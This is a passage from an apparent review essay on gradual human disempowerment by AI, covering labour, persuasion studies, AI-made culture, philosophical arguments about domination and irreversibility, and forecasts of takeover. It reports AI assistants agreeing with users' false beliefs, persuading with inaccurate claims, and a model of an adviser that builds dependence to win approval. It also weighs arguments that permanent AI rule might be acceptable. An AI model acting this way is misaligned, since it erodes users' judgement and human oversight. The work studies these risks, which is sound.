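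The British case therefore supports Kulveit less than he suggests. Some other monarchs have lost power with far less fighting. From the ninth century, the Fujiwara family in Japan gained control over the emperors largely by marrying their daughters into the imperial family and ruling as regents. That is closer to what Kulveit fears. But the Fujiwara wanted power and worked for generations to get it, so this example doesn't show that a ruler can lose control to advisers who have no ambitions.

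A historian could study many rulers who became figureheads and check how often their officials had threatened them or schemed against them. If officials had almost always done one or the other, Davidson would have good reason to think that human leaders could keep control of AIs that don't seek power. If some rulers lost control only because government had become too complicated for them, Kulveit's comparison would be much stronger.

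### Whether soldiers mattered more than workers

Some people who accept that ordinary citizens could lose their influence think Kulveit and colleagues put too much weight on work. Rulers have always needed peasants to grow food, yet treated them very badly for most of history. On this view, conditions improved when firearms made it possible to train ordinary men quickly and worthwhile to field huge armies, because kings then needed the loyalty of people who knew how to shoot. The improvement would end once machines could do the fighting, even if human workers were still valuable.

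Kulveit and colleagues include soldiers in their argument. Kulveit thinks one kind of power can often be used to gain another. For example, an oil state that doesn't need to tax its citizens can hire foreign mercenaries to control them. He also points out that modern armies are already small compared with the populations they could suppress, and he thinks culture and economic dependence help stop them from doing so.

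*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studied the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. It found that armies grew enormously in the 19th century, when railways could move and supply them, and that mass armies became less attractive in the late 20th century, when missiles and other precise weapons could do much of the damage from a distance. If mass armies were the main reason that governments listened to people, democracy should have weakened as those armies shrank, but Americans kept the vote after the United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973.

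This weakens the army account but does not refute it. Governments may be slow to take back rights that people already have, and even a small army consists of people who might disobey. Many countries also gave the vote to women, few of whom had fought, although a great many had worked in munitions factories and on farms during the world wars. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find countries that relied heavily on ordinary people for work but not for fighting, or the reverse, and compare how those countries' governments treated ordinary people.

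Trammell and Patel suggest a third source of influence: the ability to do damage. People may not be needed for production but could still be dangerous enough that governments have to listen to them. AI might increase this power, for example by making it easier to create a biological weapon. Trammell and Patel hope people will have enough of this power to demand a say but not enough to destroy the world. They don't explain how to achieve that, and a government would have strong reason to disarm anyone who seemed dangerous, as Duvenaud fears.

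If political power depends more on soldiers than on workers, people could lose most jobs and still keep that power as long as humans staffed the police and the army. A country could try to guarantee human staffing by law. The law would be hardest to uphold during a war, when a general could argue that keeping human soldiers meant losing to an enemy that had replaced its own.

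## Whether AI-made culture would change what people want

People who kept their wealth and their votes could still lose influence if AI changed what they wanted to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that culture could become harmful to people once it no longer depends on them to pass it on. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that AIs will make most of what people watch and read. But he thinks people will keep choosing what to pay for, so producers will have to give them what they want.

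### Supply and demand

Davidson's argument builds on his claim that people will have much more money than AIs, so even a chatbot that makes its users miserable has to find human customers. He admits that some products, such as TikTok, exploit people's weaknesses. But he expects people who fall for such products to do visibly badly and lose status, while people who choose things that are good for them do well. He expects everyone else, including later generations, to copy the people who are flourishing. An ideology that favoured human extinction would also have to overcome people's strong instincts against dying.

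He doesn't claim this argument is conclusive. He also thinks very hostile cultures could develop if people had already lost their money and legal protections.

Kulveit replied that Davidson was thinking too much like an economist. Economists usually take people's preferences as given and ask how producers respond to them. Kulveit thinks people get their preferences largely from culture, so whoever produces most of the culture also decides much of what people will want. Suppose an AI tells a girl most of the stories she hears before she is ten, and the wise characters in them always let a machine decide. At thirty, she pays for an assistant that makes all her decisions. She controls demand, as Davidson says, but the AI's stories helped form her preferences.

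Kulveit's own example is about people with influence but hardly any money. He says people in India and Pakistan run some of the anonymous accounts that influence right-wing American discussion on Twitter, and that they earn their living mainly from posting. Yet he thinks they affect the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer.

Davidson found this interesting but saw a difference, because people will own the AIs that make culture. He also thought that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced Musk's influence, as the copying argument predicts.

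A defender of the original paper replied that owners might not use their control, for the same reason Duvenaud's video makers keep producing clickbait. Shareholders of a company that runs AI accounts would probably want as many clicks as possible.

The copying argument is also weak because it depends on people recognising who is flourishing. It is easy to see that someone who can't put down his phone isn't. But if the culture comes to admire handing power to AI, as Krueger fears, flourishing would be harder to recognise, and people would copy those who hand over power. Davidson agrees that culture will shift this way even if people keep their wealth, though this worries him mainly if the AIs are misaligned.

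### Whether a small share of the funding would be enough

One commenter on Davidson's post thought that people could keep their culture even if AIs controlled most of the economy. Suppose that groups who want humans to stay in charge fund 1% of the AIs that make films and posts, and groups who want AIs in charge fund the other 99%. There is a limit to how engaging a film can be. If 1% of the funding is enough to get close to that limit, both sides will make about equally engaging films, and viewers will watch the ones whose message they prefer.

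The commenter contrasted this with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire even though he was hostile to it. The courtiers would probably have preferred an equally witty royalist, but there wasn't one. AI could supply a writer that witty for every cause. The commenter also thought Voltaire succeeded partly because he was right, and hoped that AIs would persuade people to give up power only if that was the right choice.

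This is a good reply to the fear that human culture would lose because it was badly made. But it assumes that people will still prefer the pro-human message when they choose, and Kulveit argues that the other 99% of content may have changed their preferences by then. It also assumes that viewers see both films. If a feed picks videos at random from everything available, 99 in every 100 will come from the other side, regardless of how good the pro-human one is.

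### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* provides evidence about what people already ask of AI, drawn from 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. One model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A stronger model rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", on whether the conversation could give the user false beliefs, whether the user was leaving moral judgements to the AI, and whether the user was handing over personal decisions. When people rated a sample, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of theirs.

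Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but less than 1% of those about software.

The AI seldom invented the false beliefs. More often, a user who already suspected something, such as that his colleagues were spying on him, asked whether he was right, and the AI emphatically agreed. The AI was therefore meeting a demand that already existed, as Davidson would expect, but this didn't protect the user.

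The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, even when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Users were less approving when they had, for example, sent a message the AI wrote for them and regretted it.

This is a problem for Davidson, because customers won't punish a harm they haven't noticed. But he is relying on what friends and neighbours notice over years, and we can't tell whether they would notice the harm from ratings people give at the end of a conversation.

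Developers might correct the problem in training, but the study suggests that their usual methods don't reliably do so. It tested a preference model, a system that scores possible answers so that an AI can learn to give better ones. On 360 prompts designed to get an AI to take over a user's judgement, picking the highest-scoring answers had little effect on how often the AI did so.

The most relevant question for Kulveit's claim is whether anyone's values changed. In the December conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of cases and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no cases in which a user had adopted a moral judgement that wasn't really her own. But they looked for signs such as regret within the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed would have nothing to regret, so the study is poorly suited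 to detecting the change Kulveit expects. It also followed conversations rather than people, so it can't show how anyone's wants developed over a year.

Problem conversations made up a larger share of rated conversations in late 2025 than in late 2024. The researchers don't know why, but the group of people leaving ratings may have changed.

### How far AI can move opinions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured changes in opinion directly, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

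AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, had helped to choose the topics, and had spent about eight hours on paid research. When 43 of them came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they did slightly better, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

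AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims, averaging about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to changes of opinion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. This counts against the commenter's hope that AIs would mostly persuade people of things that are right, at least if nobody checks what the AIs say.

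In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

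One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, which somewhat supports Davidson's view. But a person might talk to the same assistant every day for ten years, and nobody has tested whether the effects would add up. If they fade and have to be renewed, influence depends mostly on who talks to people most often. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point that in mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than how persuasive it is. That weakens the argument that 1% of the funding would be enough, because the other side could reach people much more often even if its films were no better.

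The experiments are also about opinions on particular policies, and someone may change her mind about a tax without changing what she wants from life. The researchers also chose which side the AI argued for, which is how Davidson expects owners to use it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could go to the companies that supply such AIs, because they decide which positions their models argue for. If so, the result would be closer to power concentration than to gradual disempowerment.

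### When AI does the choosing

Davidson's argument also assumes that people themselves choose what they buy. A family might instead ask an AI assistant to pick a film or order a kettle. The money would still be theirs, but the assistant's choices would affect which producers succeed.

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues, including Kulveit, tested whether language models prefer text written by language models. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new descriptions of 109 products from a shopping website, then showed various models the human and AI descriptions of the same product and asked which one to buy. GPT-4 picked its own description over the human one 87% or 88% of the time, depending on how the descriptions were written. Human research assistants making the same comparison picked GPT-4's description only 28% of the time. With summaries of scientific papers, however, the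 assistants, like the models, tended to prefer GPT-4's version, so the models may simply have been choosing the better text there.

A larger version, published in 2025, had five models each write and choose, and added 250 film plots. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed its 21,828 valid choices. On average, the models chose the AI-written text about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

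Żatuchin tested whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. The difference was about two percentage points, which could easily have been chance, and the experiment would probably have detected a difference of five. The models seem to share a bias toward AI-written text, so a shopper couldn't expect to avoid it by switching to another company's assistant. A writer who wanted these assistants to recommend her work would have reason to let AI rewrite it.

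The figures for any one pair of models are less reliable because models often chose a text by its position, first or second, regardless of content. In the runs where Żatuchin could check this, order decided the choice for between 8% and 84% of items. The researchers showed every pair of texts in both orders, so this effect should mostly have hidden the preference for AI text rather than created it.

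None of this shows that people would end up with worse things. Both descriptions were of the same kettle or film, so the family would get the same one either way. To find out how much worse off the bias could leave them, researchers would have to give the human description to the better product and measure how much better it had to be before the AI chose it. The models tested are also old by now, and newer ones may choose differently.

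Laurito and colleagues are more worried about sellers, who might have to pay for AI-written descriptions to compete. That would put people who write their own at a disadvantage. It would threaten culture as a whole only if AIs made a large share of the choices and their owners didn't correct them. A family could complain if it disliked the films its assistant picked, but it might never hear about the films the assistant passed over.

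### An adviser people stop questioning

A person can also lose control without any change in what she wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) models this mathematically, with one person and one AI adviser. The adviser can only talk, but the more the person relies on it, the more of her actions it effectively chooses.

Oberman compares this to a driver who asks an assistant for directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't work out the route alone. The model tracks her reliance, which is the share of the time she does what the adviser suggests. After each round of advice, it becomes

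new reliance = (1 − δ) × old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

where η is how strongly the message encourages her to depend on the adviser, and δ is how quickly reliance fades.

Oberman measures her loss with a disempowerment index. It starts with how well she could have done without the adviser, judged by what she wanted at the beginning, and subtracts how well she can do now. The difference has three parts:

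- *Harm already done.* If the adviser talked her into selling her house, she has lost it even if she never listens again.
- *Loss of control from now on.* She will follow the adviser some of the time, so there is less she can be sure of achieving if its advice is bad.
- *A credit for good advice.* If the adviser in fact helps her, this reduces the index and can make it negative.

The adviser tries to win her approval, and Oberman assumes that people approve more of an adviser they already rely on. In his main numerical example, a message that builds dependence is slightly less useful, which immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units. If she doesn't yet rely on the adviser at all, the message also raises her reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round conversation, the discounted gains total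 only 0.097 units, less than the initial loss, so the adviser just answers her questions. In a 16-round conversation they total 0.102, so it starts to build dependence.

With the same numbers, if the conversation never ended and her reliance never faded, the adviser would encourage dependence for 64 rounds, until she followed its advice about 47% of the time. A safety test on the first day would find nothing wrong, because her reliance would still be zero. Oberman finds that regularly wiping the adviser's memory can remove its incentive to build dependence, and that a fixed limit on reliance can restrict her loss of control. But neither measure undoes past harm, and customers may well prefer an assistant that remembers them.

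The model assumes that a person who doesn't follow the advice ignores it completely, whereas a real driver might infer from it that there was traffic ahead and find her own way around. It also assumes that the person's ability to manage alone never declines, and that she has only one adviser. Davidson could object that a sensible customer would switch to a better one.

*Who's in Charge?* gives some support to the assumption about approval, since users liked the riskier conversations more. But Oberman's model leaves out changes in what the person wants, which he defers to later work, so it can't settle the dispute between Davidson and Kulveit. He also says the model's guarantees apply to one relationship, not to a whole society. A law limiting how much people rely on AI would have to come from people who use AI advisers themselves.

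### What would show who is right

Researchers could give thousands of volunteers assistants with different outlooks and follow them for ten years. One assistant might encourage people to make their own decisions, and another to leave decisions to AI. At the start, the volunteers would say what they valued and which changes in themselves they would welcome. If they gradually adopted their assistant's outlook, including the parts they had said they didn't want, and then paid for more of the same, that would favour Kulveit's view. If they noticed the pressure and switched to another assistant, that would favour Davidson's.

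A change in values wouldn't be enough, since people's values change anyway. Researchers would need to compare the volunteers with people who seldom used AI. They would also have to ask why the volunteers' values had changed, because some might have heard a good argument.

Davidson's claim about copying is easier to test. Suppose heavy users of AI companions in one town lose friends and do badly at work. If their younger siblings then use companions less, people are learning from the harm, as he predicts. If use keeps spreading even though everyone can see the harm, they aren't learning, or at least not fast enough.

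The argument about funding also implies that, as AI makes more of what people can watch, a cause that pays for 1% of it should keep far more than 1% of the audience, as long as people like its message. If its audience shrank in line with its share of the output, even among people who said they agreed with it, making good films wouldn't be enough to save the cause.

These studies could each take longer than the cultural change they are meant to detect. Shorter studies could at least test whether repeated conversations have lasting effects, which Hackenburg and colleagues recommend as a next step.

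## What people would lose if they were prosperous but powerless

Much of the worry about gradual disempowerment is that people might end up hungry, cheated or dead. To find out whether powerlessness is bad in itself, suppose none of this happens. Everyone has a good home, excellent medical care and a permanent income. AIs run the economy and the state, and people cannot change how the AIs run them.

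Barnett thinks a future in which people are prosperous but powerless could be good from an impartial point of view. Anyone who disagrees needs an objection that doesn't depend on poverty or violence coming back later, and there are at least four. People could no longer decide what humanity does with its resources. They would live at the AIs' mercy. Nobody could correct a mistake. And the AIs' achievements might be worth nothing, because the AIs might not experience anything.

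### Losing a say in what humanity does

Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment an "enormous loss of human potential", even if nobody's quality of life falls. In the future they describe, almost all economic activity eventually goes into things like building computers and running calculations that no human understands or cares about. People might still pay for hospitals and orchestras out of their own income, but they couldn't decide whether the other planets should become parks, cities or data centres.

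The paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) says that losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Humanity might go extinct, or civilisation might collapse for good or survive as an unrecoverable dystopia with little or no value.

Ord's definition supports the paper less than it seems to, because powerlessness alone doesn't meet it; the futures also have to be bad. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he says "humanity" should include any new moral agents people create. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, which quotes this passage, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity just as broadly. If AIs turned out to be moral agents and used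 the planets well, humanity in Ord's sense might keep its potential even though no human had a say. So anyone who calls this outcome a catastrophe has to argue that AIs would use the resources worse than people would have.

The answer also depends on how one measures the loss. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define an existential catastrophe as a loss of potential or as a loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose that if people stay in charge, there is a 30% chance of a future worth 100 and a 70% chance of one worth 10, which gives an expected value of 37. Suppose also that if AIs take charge permanently, the future will certainly be worth 50. An AI takeover would then raise the expected value from 37 to 50, but if "potential" means the best future still within reach, it would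 reduce humanity's potential from 100 to 50. Two people who agreed on these numbers could still disagree about whether humanity had suffered an enormous loss.

The best objection is that most individuals already have almost no influence over civilisation. A nurse in Manila with one vote and an ordinary salary might not notice if AIs took over humanity's decisions tomorrow.

But a million nurses together have a lot of influence. One vote almost never decides an election, yet governments behave very differently when there are no elections. So people as a group would lose something real. Few of them would feel the loss, because each person's share of influence is so small, and someone who thinks a life can go badly only by feeling bad could deny that the nurse has lost anything. But if she cares what happens to the forests, or to humanity after her death, she has lost her small share in deciding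 it.

A prosperous but powerless person might keep full control of her own life, choosing her friends, her religion and how to spend her days. Chin and colleagues point out that people can have control at one level and lose it at another. She would have lost it only at the highest level.

### Living at someone else's mercy

Republican philosophers (the term is unrelated to the American party) say that people who live under someone else's power are unfree, even if nobody interferes with them. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the examples of a slave and a spouse in this position. Both have what philosophers call negative liberty, meaning that nobody stops them from doing what they want, which many people think is enough to make someone free.

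Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to revive this view, calls the condition domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider what the other wants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), he describes how American colonists complained about taxes from London. Even if the tax was only a penny, a parliament that could take one penny could also take their last. They thought this power made them unfree even if the British government was kind.

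Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the idea to superintelligent AI. A kind owner may give a dog the run of the house, but the dog can play only for as long as the owner allows it. He thinks people would be in the same position under an AI that cared about them. Even if the AI asked what they wanted and listened to the answer, they would also need to be able to overthrow it. They would be free only if it were unable to harm them, even if it were guaranteed never to want to.

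The pensioner in Kulveit's comparison seems to be a counterexample to the claim that depending on others makes people unfree, because she depends on the state but nobody wrongs her by supporting her. If the claim were true, a large part of the population of every rich country would be unfree.

Pettit can answer that the pensioner has some way to fight back, since she can vote, take the pension office to court and complain to a newspaper. He lists the institutions that keep a state's power from being arbitrary, including regular elections, a constitution, independent courts, and a requirement that the government give reasons that people can challenge. So dependence alone is not the problem. Whether someone living on income from AIs would be more like the pensioner or the dog depends on whether she could take the AIs to a court they had to obey.

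Bales suggests an intermediate possibility, in which AIs that cared about people set up institutions to limit what any AI could do to a person, so no single AI could cut off someone's income on a whim. But people wouldn't control those institutions. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Pettit thinks a state avoids domination only if its citizens share control equally over those in power. The paper adds that this is hard to achieve when the ruler is far more capable than the people it rules.

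Luck (2024) objects in *Freedom, AI and God* that Sparrow's argument also applies to a perfectly good God, who could interfere in anyone's life and whom nobody could overthrow. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that no such God exists, which many would find hard to accept.

Luck also compares two futures. In both, people grow decadent and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. In one, the AI can't act against humanity's interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can overrule people and stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the AI dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, provided something can still stop them for the right reasons.

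His example shows that other things can matter more than being free from domination, but not that domination is harmless. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler, so the two disagree more about how much freedom is worth than about AI.

Sparrow's case is also weaker if everyone's comfort is guaranteed. He says that people would try to please the AI, as dogs try to please their owners, and would find it hard to plan while worrying about how it might react. People who knew that their comfort would last would have less reason to please the AI or worry about its reactions. His remaining claim is that having a master is bad even if the master never makes any difference to your life. Someone who thinks of freedom as the absence of interference will reject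 that claim, and probably no evidence could change their mind.

### Mistakes that nobody could undo

People can worry about losing power permanently, whatever they think freedom is. They have often been wrong about what is good, and without power they couldn't correct later mistakes.

The mistake could leave every human comfortable. Suppose that in 2050 people hand over power to AIs that will carry out their present wishes forever, including a wish for plenty of cheap meat. By 2120 most people are convinced that factory farming is a terrible wrong, but the AIs keep the farms running. Chin and colleagues count the ability to change one's goals as part of being in control. These people have lost that ability, even though the AIs are doing exactly what people once asked.

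Economists call the benefit of being able to change your mind option value. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI rule will turn out 10 units better than human rule, and a 20% chance that it will turn out 30 units worse. The expected gain from a permanent handover is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

If people can instead take power back when things go badly, they might lose only 3 units before they do so. The expected gain is then

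0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4

The ability to revoke the handover is worth the difference, 5.4 units, so it is worth keeping only if people lose less than that by keeping it. They might lose more, for example if a country had to train thousands of human officials who might never be needed, and fell behind its rivals as a result.

Duvenaud makes the same point informally when he says that people who stay in control can still create a civilisation of AIs later. But waiting can also close off options, because a human dictator could use the time to make his own values permanent.

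Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep it or get it back. A country that leaves nearly every decision to AI might still have a reliable way to take those decisions back, while a country with a human minister in every office might have permanently lost the ability to overrule the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a collapsed civilisation's failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that it can't recover. The same difficulty applies to lost influence, so people might not know whether they could take power back until they tried.

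Someone could reply that humanity might knowingly accept these losses and agree to permanent AI rule. A woman who donates a kidney can't get it back, but nobody has wronged her if she understood the risks. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays in each position. The coach doesn't disempower the players, because they have agreed to this and benefit from it.

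But a player can usually leave the team, and the donor gave away only her own kidney. A permanent handover would bind everyone who voted against it and everyone born afterwards.

People might also agree for bad reasons. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines them becoming "happy slaves" who let an AI choose their dinner, their partners and their votes because making decisions is tiring. Their consent could show that nobody had wronged them, but not that they had chosen well, especially if AI-made culture had taught them to want this, as Kulveit fears. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, Ord distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, those that some people impose on the rest, and those that most people living in them want. The last kind would include this case.

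### Success that nobody experiences

Bostrom has described a technologically advanced society that contains no being whose welfare matters, which he says would in a sense be "an uninhabited society". Its machines might cure every disease and prove every theorem, but nobody would benefit.

If prosperous but powerless people used 1% of the world's resources and unconscious AIs used the other 99% for their own purposes, nearly all of those resources would be wasted. 80,000 Hours says that a society of happy people living under benevolent AIs could look like a utopia, but it also lists gradual replacement by AIs with no conscious experiences among the ways the future could lose most of its value.

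One objection is that AIs may have experiences, as Barnett expects. If he is right, their lives could add far more value than people's lives do now, because there could be so many of them.

But AIs that can enjoy life may also be able to suffer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they feel nothing, a 30% chance that they have good lives worth +1 each, and a 20% chance that they have miserable lives worth −1 each. The expected value of an AI life is then +0.1. If the last two probabilities are swapped, it is −0.1. When a small change in a guess can turn a huge benefit into a huge harm, people have a strong reason to find out more before doing anything permanent.

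This concern is about who or what uses the resources, and only indirectly about power. People could stay in charge and still waste the resources just as thoroughly by covering the planets with unconscious machines that did nothing for anyone.

### Four test cases

Four cases help to show which of these concerns explains a particular judgement. In the first three, the AIs use the world's resources for people's benefit, so it doesn't matter whether the AIs themselves have experiences.

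| Case | Do people lose their say? | Do AIs dominate them? | Are mistakes permanent? | Is the success empty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs replace a cruel dictator | Only the dictator does | Yes, as he did before | If nobody can remove the AIs | No |
| Benevolent AI rule that people can revoke | No, they lend it | No | No | No |
| The same rule, but people can't revoke it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
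| Unconscious systems replace people | Yes | Nobody is left to dominate | Yes | Yes |

Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from people losing democratic control. His term "disenfranchisement" covers both, because he counts even one dictator's whims as human influence. Suppose a man rules the whole world brutally, and the AIs running his government gradually come to govern without him and start treating everyone well. Humanity would then have no influence left, even though almost nobody but the dictator had any to lose. Most people would call this an improvement, because a tyrant's influence isn't worth much to anyone else.

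His subjects still have a master, however, and they may be worse off in one way. They might have hoped to govern themselves after the dictator died, but they can't hope for that if nobody can ever remove the AIs.

Suppose a democratic country lets a benevolent AI govern it, and citizens vote every five years on whether to keep it. Human officials keep up their training, and the AI can't interfere with the vote. The citizens seem to have lost very little, since they can correct a mistake within five years. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* finds that fiduciary theory, which treats a ruler as a trustee acting for the people it rules, is the theory most favorable to limited AI government. But it warns that people may lose the ability to supervise and dismiss a trustee far more capable than they are.

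A legal right to dismiss the AI wouldn't be enough. The directors in the 80,000 Hours example had the right to overrule their AI, but doing so ruined the share price. If dismissing the AI would halve citizens' incomes, they might never do it. It is hard to say how large the loss would have to be before they no longer had a real choice.

In the next case, people lose the vote but nothing else changes. The same AI makes the same decisions, and everyone is just as comfortable as before. Anyone who thinks things have got worse must be objecting to domination, to irreversibility, or to losing their share in deciding the future, because the AI treats people the same way it did before.

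Two variations help to separate the first two objections. If the AI could never make a mistake, there would be nothing to undo, but Sparrow would still object. If the AI were certain to step down after fifty years, it would dominate people until then, but a later generation could correct many of its mistakes. Someone who finds the fifty-year arrangement much more acceptable than a permanent one is worried mainly about irreversibility. That seems the stronger objection, because nobody can guarantee that a ruler will be right forever, while only some people think a harmless master is bad.

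In the last case, people choose to have fewer children in each generation, until the last human dies happy and very old. Machines that aren't conscious go on building cities. Nobody forced anyone, but most people would still call this a catastrophe, because nothing that happens afterwards is good for anybody.

If the machines were instead AIs with rich and happy lives, people who hold the succession view would accept the outcome. Anyone who still objected would have to care about something besides the total amount of good experience, such as the survival of humanity or its say in the future.

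Ord's definition is awkward here because it refers to moral agents. A machine might be able to follow moral arguments without feeling anything, and so might count as part of humanity in his sense. Whether humanity had kept its potential would then depend on whether the machine used its power to create and care for beings that can feel.

### Whose influence and whose consent

"Human control" can mean people's control over their own lives or some people's control over others. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that self-control is usually good but that control over other people is not. Suppose a few families own nearly all the robots in a country and use them to intimidate everyone else, who can still vote. If AIs take over, the families lose the power to intimidate people and everyone loses the vote. Only the loss of the vote takes away something worth protecting.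 Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how a measure of human influence should treat its distribution, so a single score for this country could fail to distinguish the two losses.

How much agreement a handover needs depends on whether people can undo it. A simple majority may be enough for a reversible handover, as it is for most laws, because a later majority can change its mind. But even if everyone alive agreed to an irreversible one, people born later would have to live with the result without having had a say.

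80,000 Hours worries that humanity could hand over control unintentionally, in a way that few people would endorse. For example, a million managers might each let an AI take over one sort of decision in one office. Each change would look small and easy to reverse, but together they would add up to a permanent loss of influence that none of the managers had agreed to.

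## How the estimates compare and how to weigh them

Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment "a substantial risk" but give no probability. A few other people have offered numbers, and forecasters have answered closely related survey questions. These figures are hard to compare because they describe different events.

### What people have estimated

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved alignment are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe". This ratio gives a probability only when combined with an estimate for the other outcome. If extreme power concentration has a 30% chance, the ratio implies 3%, and if it has a 2% chance, 0.2%. The guess leaves out scenarios that rely on intermediate misalignment, and Davidson describes his notes as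 very rough.

A commenter in one forum discussion of the paper gave a figure of about 40% for "gradual disempowerment / extreme power concentration and loss of democracy". That would include a dictatorship that relied on obedient AIs, so the commenter may be less pessimistic about gradual disempowerment itself than the figure suggests. If 36.4 of those 40 percentage points were for power concentration and 3.6 were for everyone losing power, the commenter's figures would be very close to Davidson's ratio.

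Duvenaud's estimate is higher still, at 70 to 80%. This is his probability that by 2100 "almost everything that I value has been destroyed", and it includes AI takeovers. Wiblin had asked him to divide his probability of a bad outcome between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave only the total. He may have had good reason not to split it, since he thinks the most likely future starts gradually and ends with something faster. For example, if a coup succeeds because machines have already replaced the army, it is hard to say which kind of disempowerment caused the disaster.

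Wiblin then asked how much lower the figure would be if Duvenaud valued a future full of intelligent beings doing things he doesn't now find beautiful. Duvenaud said it would probably be only 5 or 10%, roughly the chance he gives to a permanent ruler locking in the wrong values. He still expected competition to win, but under those values he would count most of the resulting futures as good. A probability of "doom" therefore combines a forecast with a value judgement, so two people who expect the same events may give very different numbers.

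### What surveys have asked

In August 2020, more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues named gradual disempowerment, an online survey went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. They estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused an existential catastrophe, assuming that one had happened because of AI. The scenario closest to gradual disempowerment was Christiano's slow-rolling catastrophe, defined in the survey as people permanently losing some of their influence. The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios, including this one, was between 10 and 12.5%.

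The question assumed an AI catastrophe, so those answers are not forecasts of how likely each scenario is overall. Someone who gave the slow scenario 10%, and thought there was a 5% chance of any AI catastrophe, would put the slow scenario's overall chance at 0.5%. The researchers also disagreed much more than the medians show, since every scenario got 70% or more from at least one of them. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

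In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied why informed people disagree so much. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read, debated and made forecasts. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events.

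By the end, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. But Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or an extreme collapse, in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A world in which people were rich but had no influence would not count, and neither would many AI takeovers. One reader thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk they expected from AI takeover.

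In another, more relevant question, they asked when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and was at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

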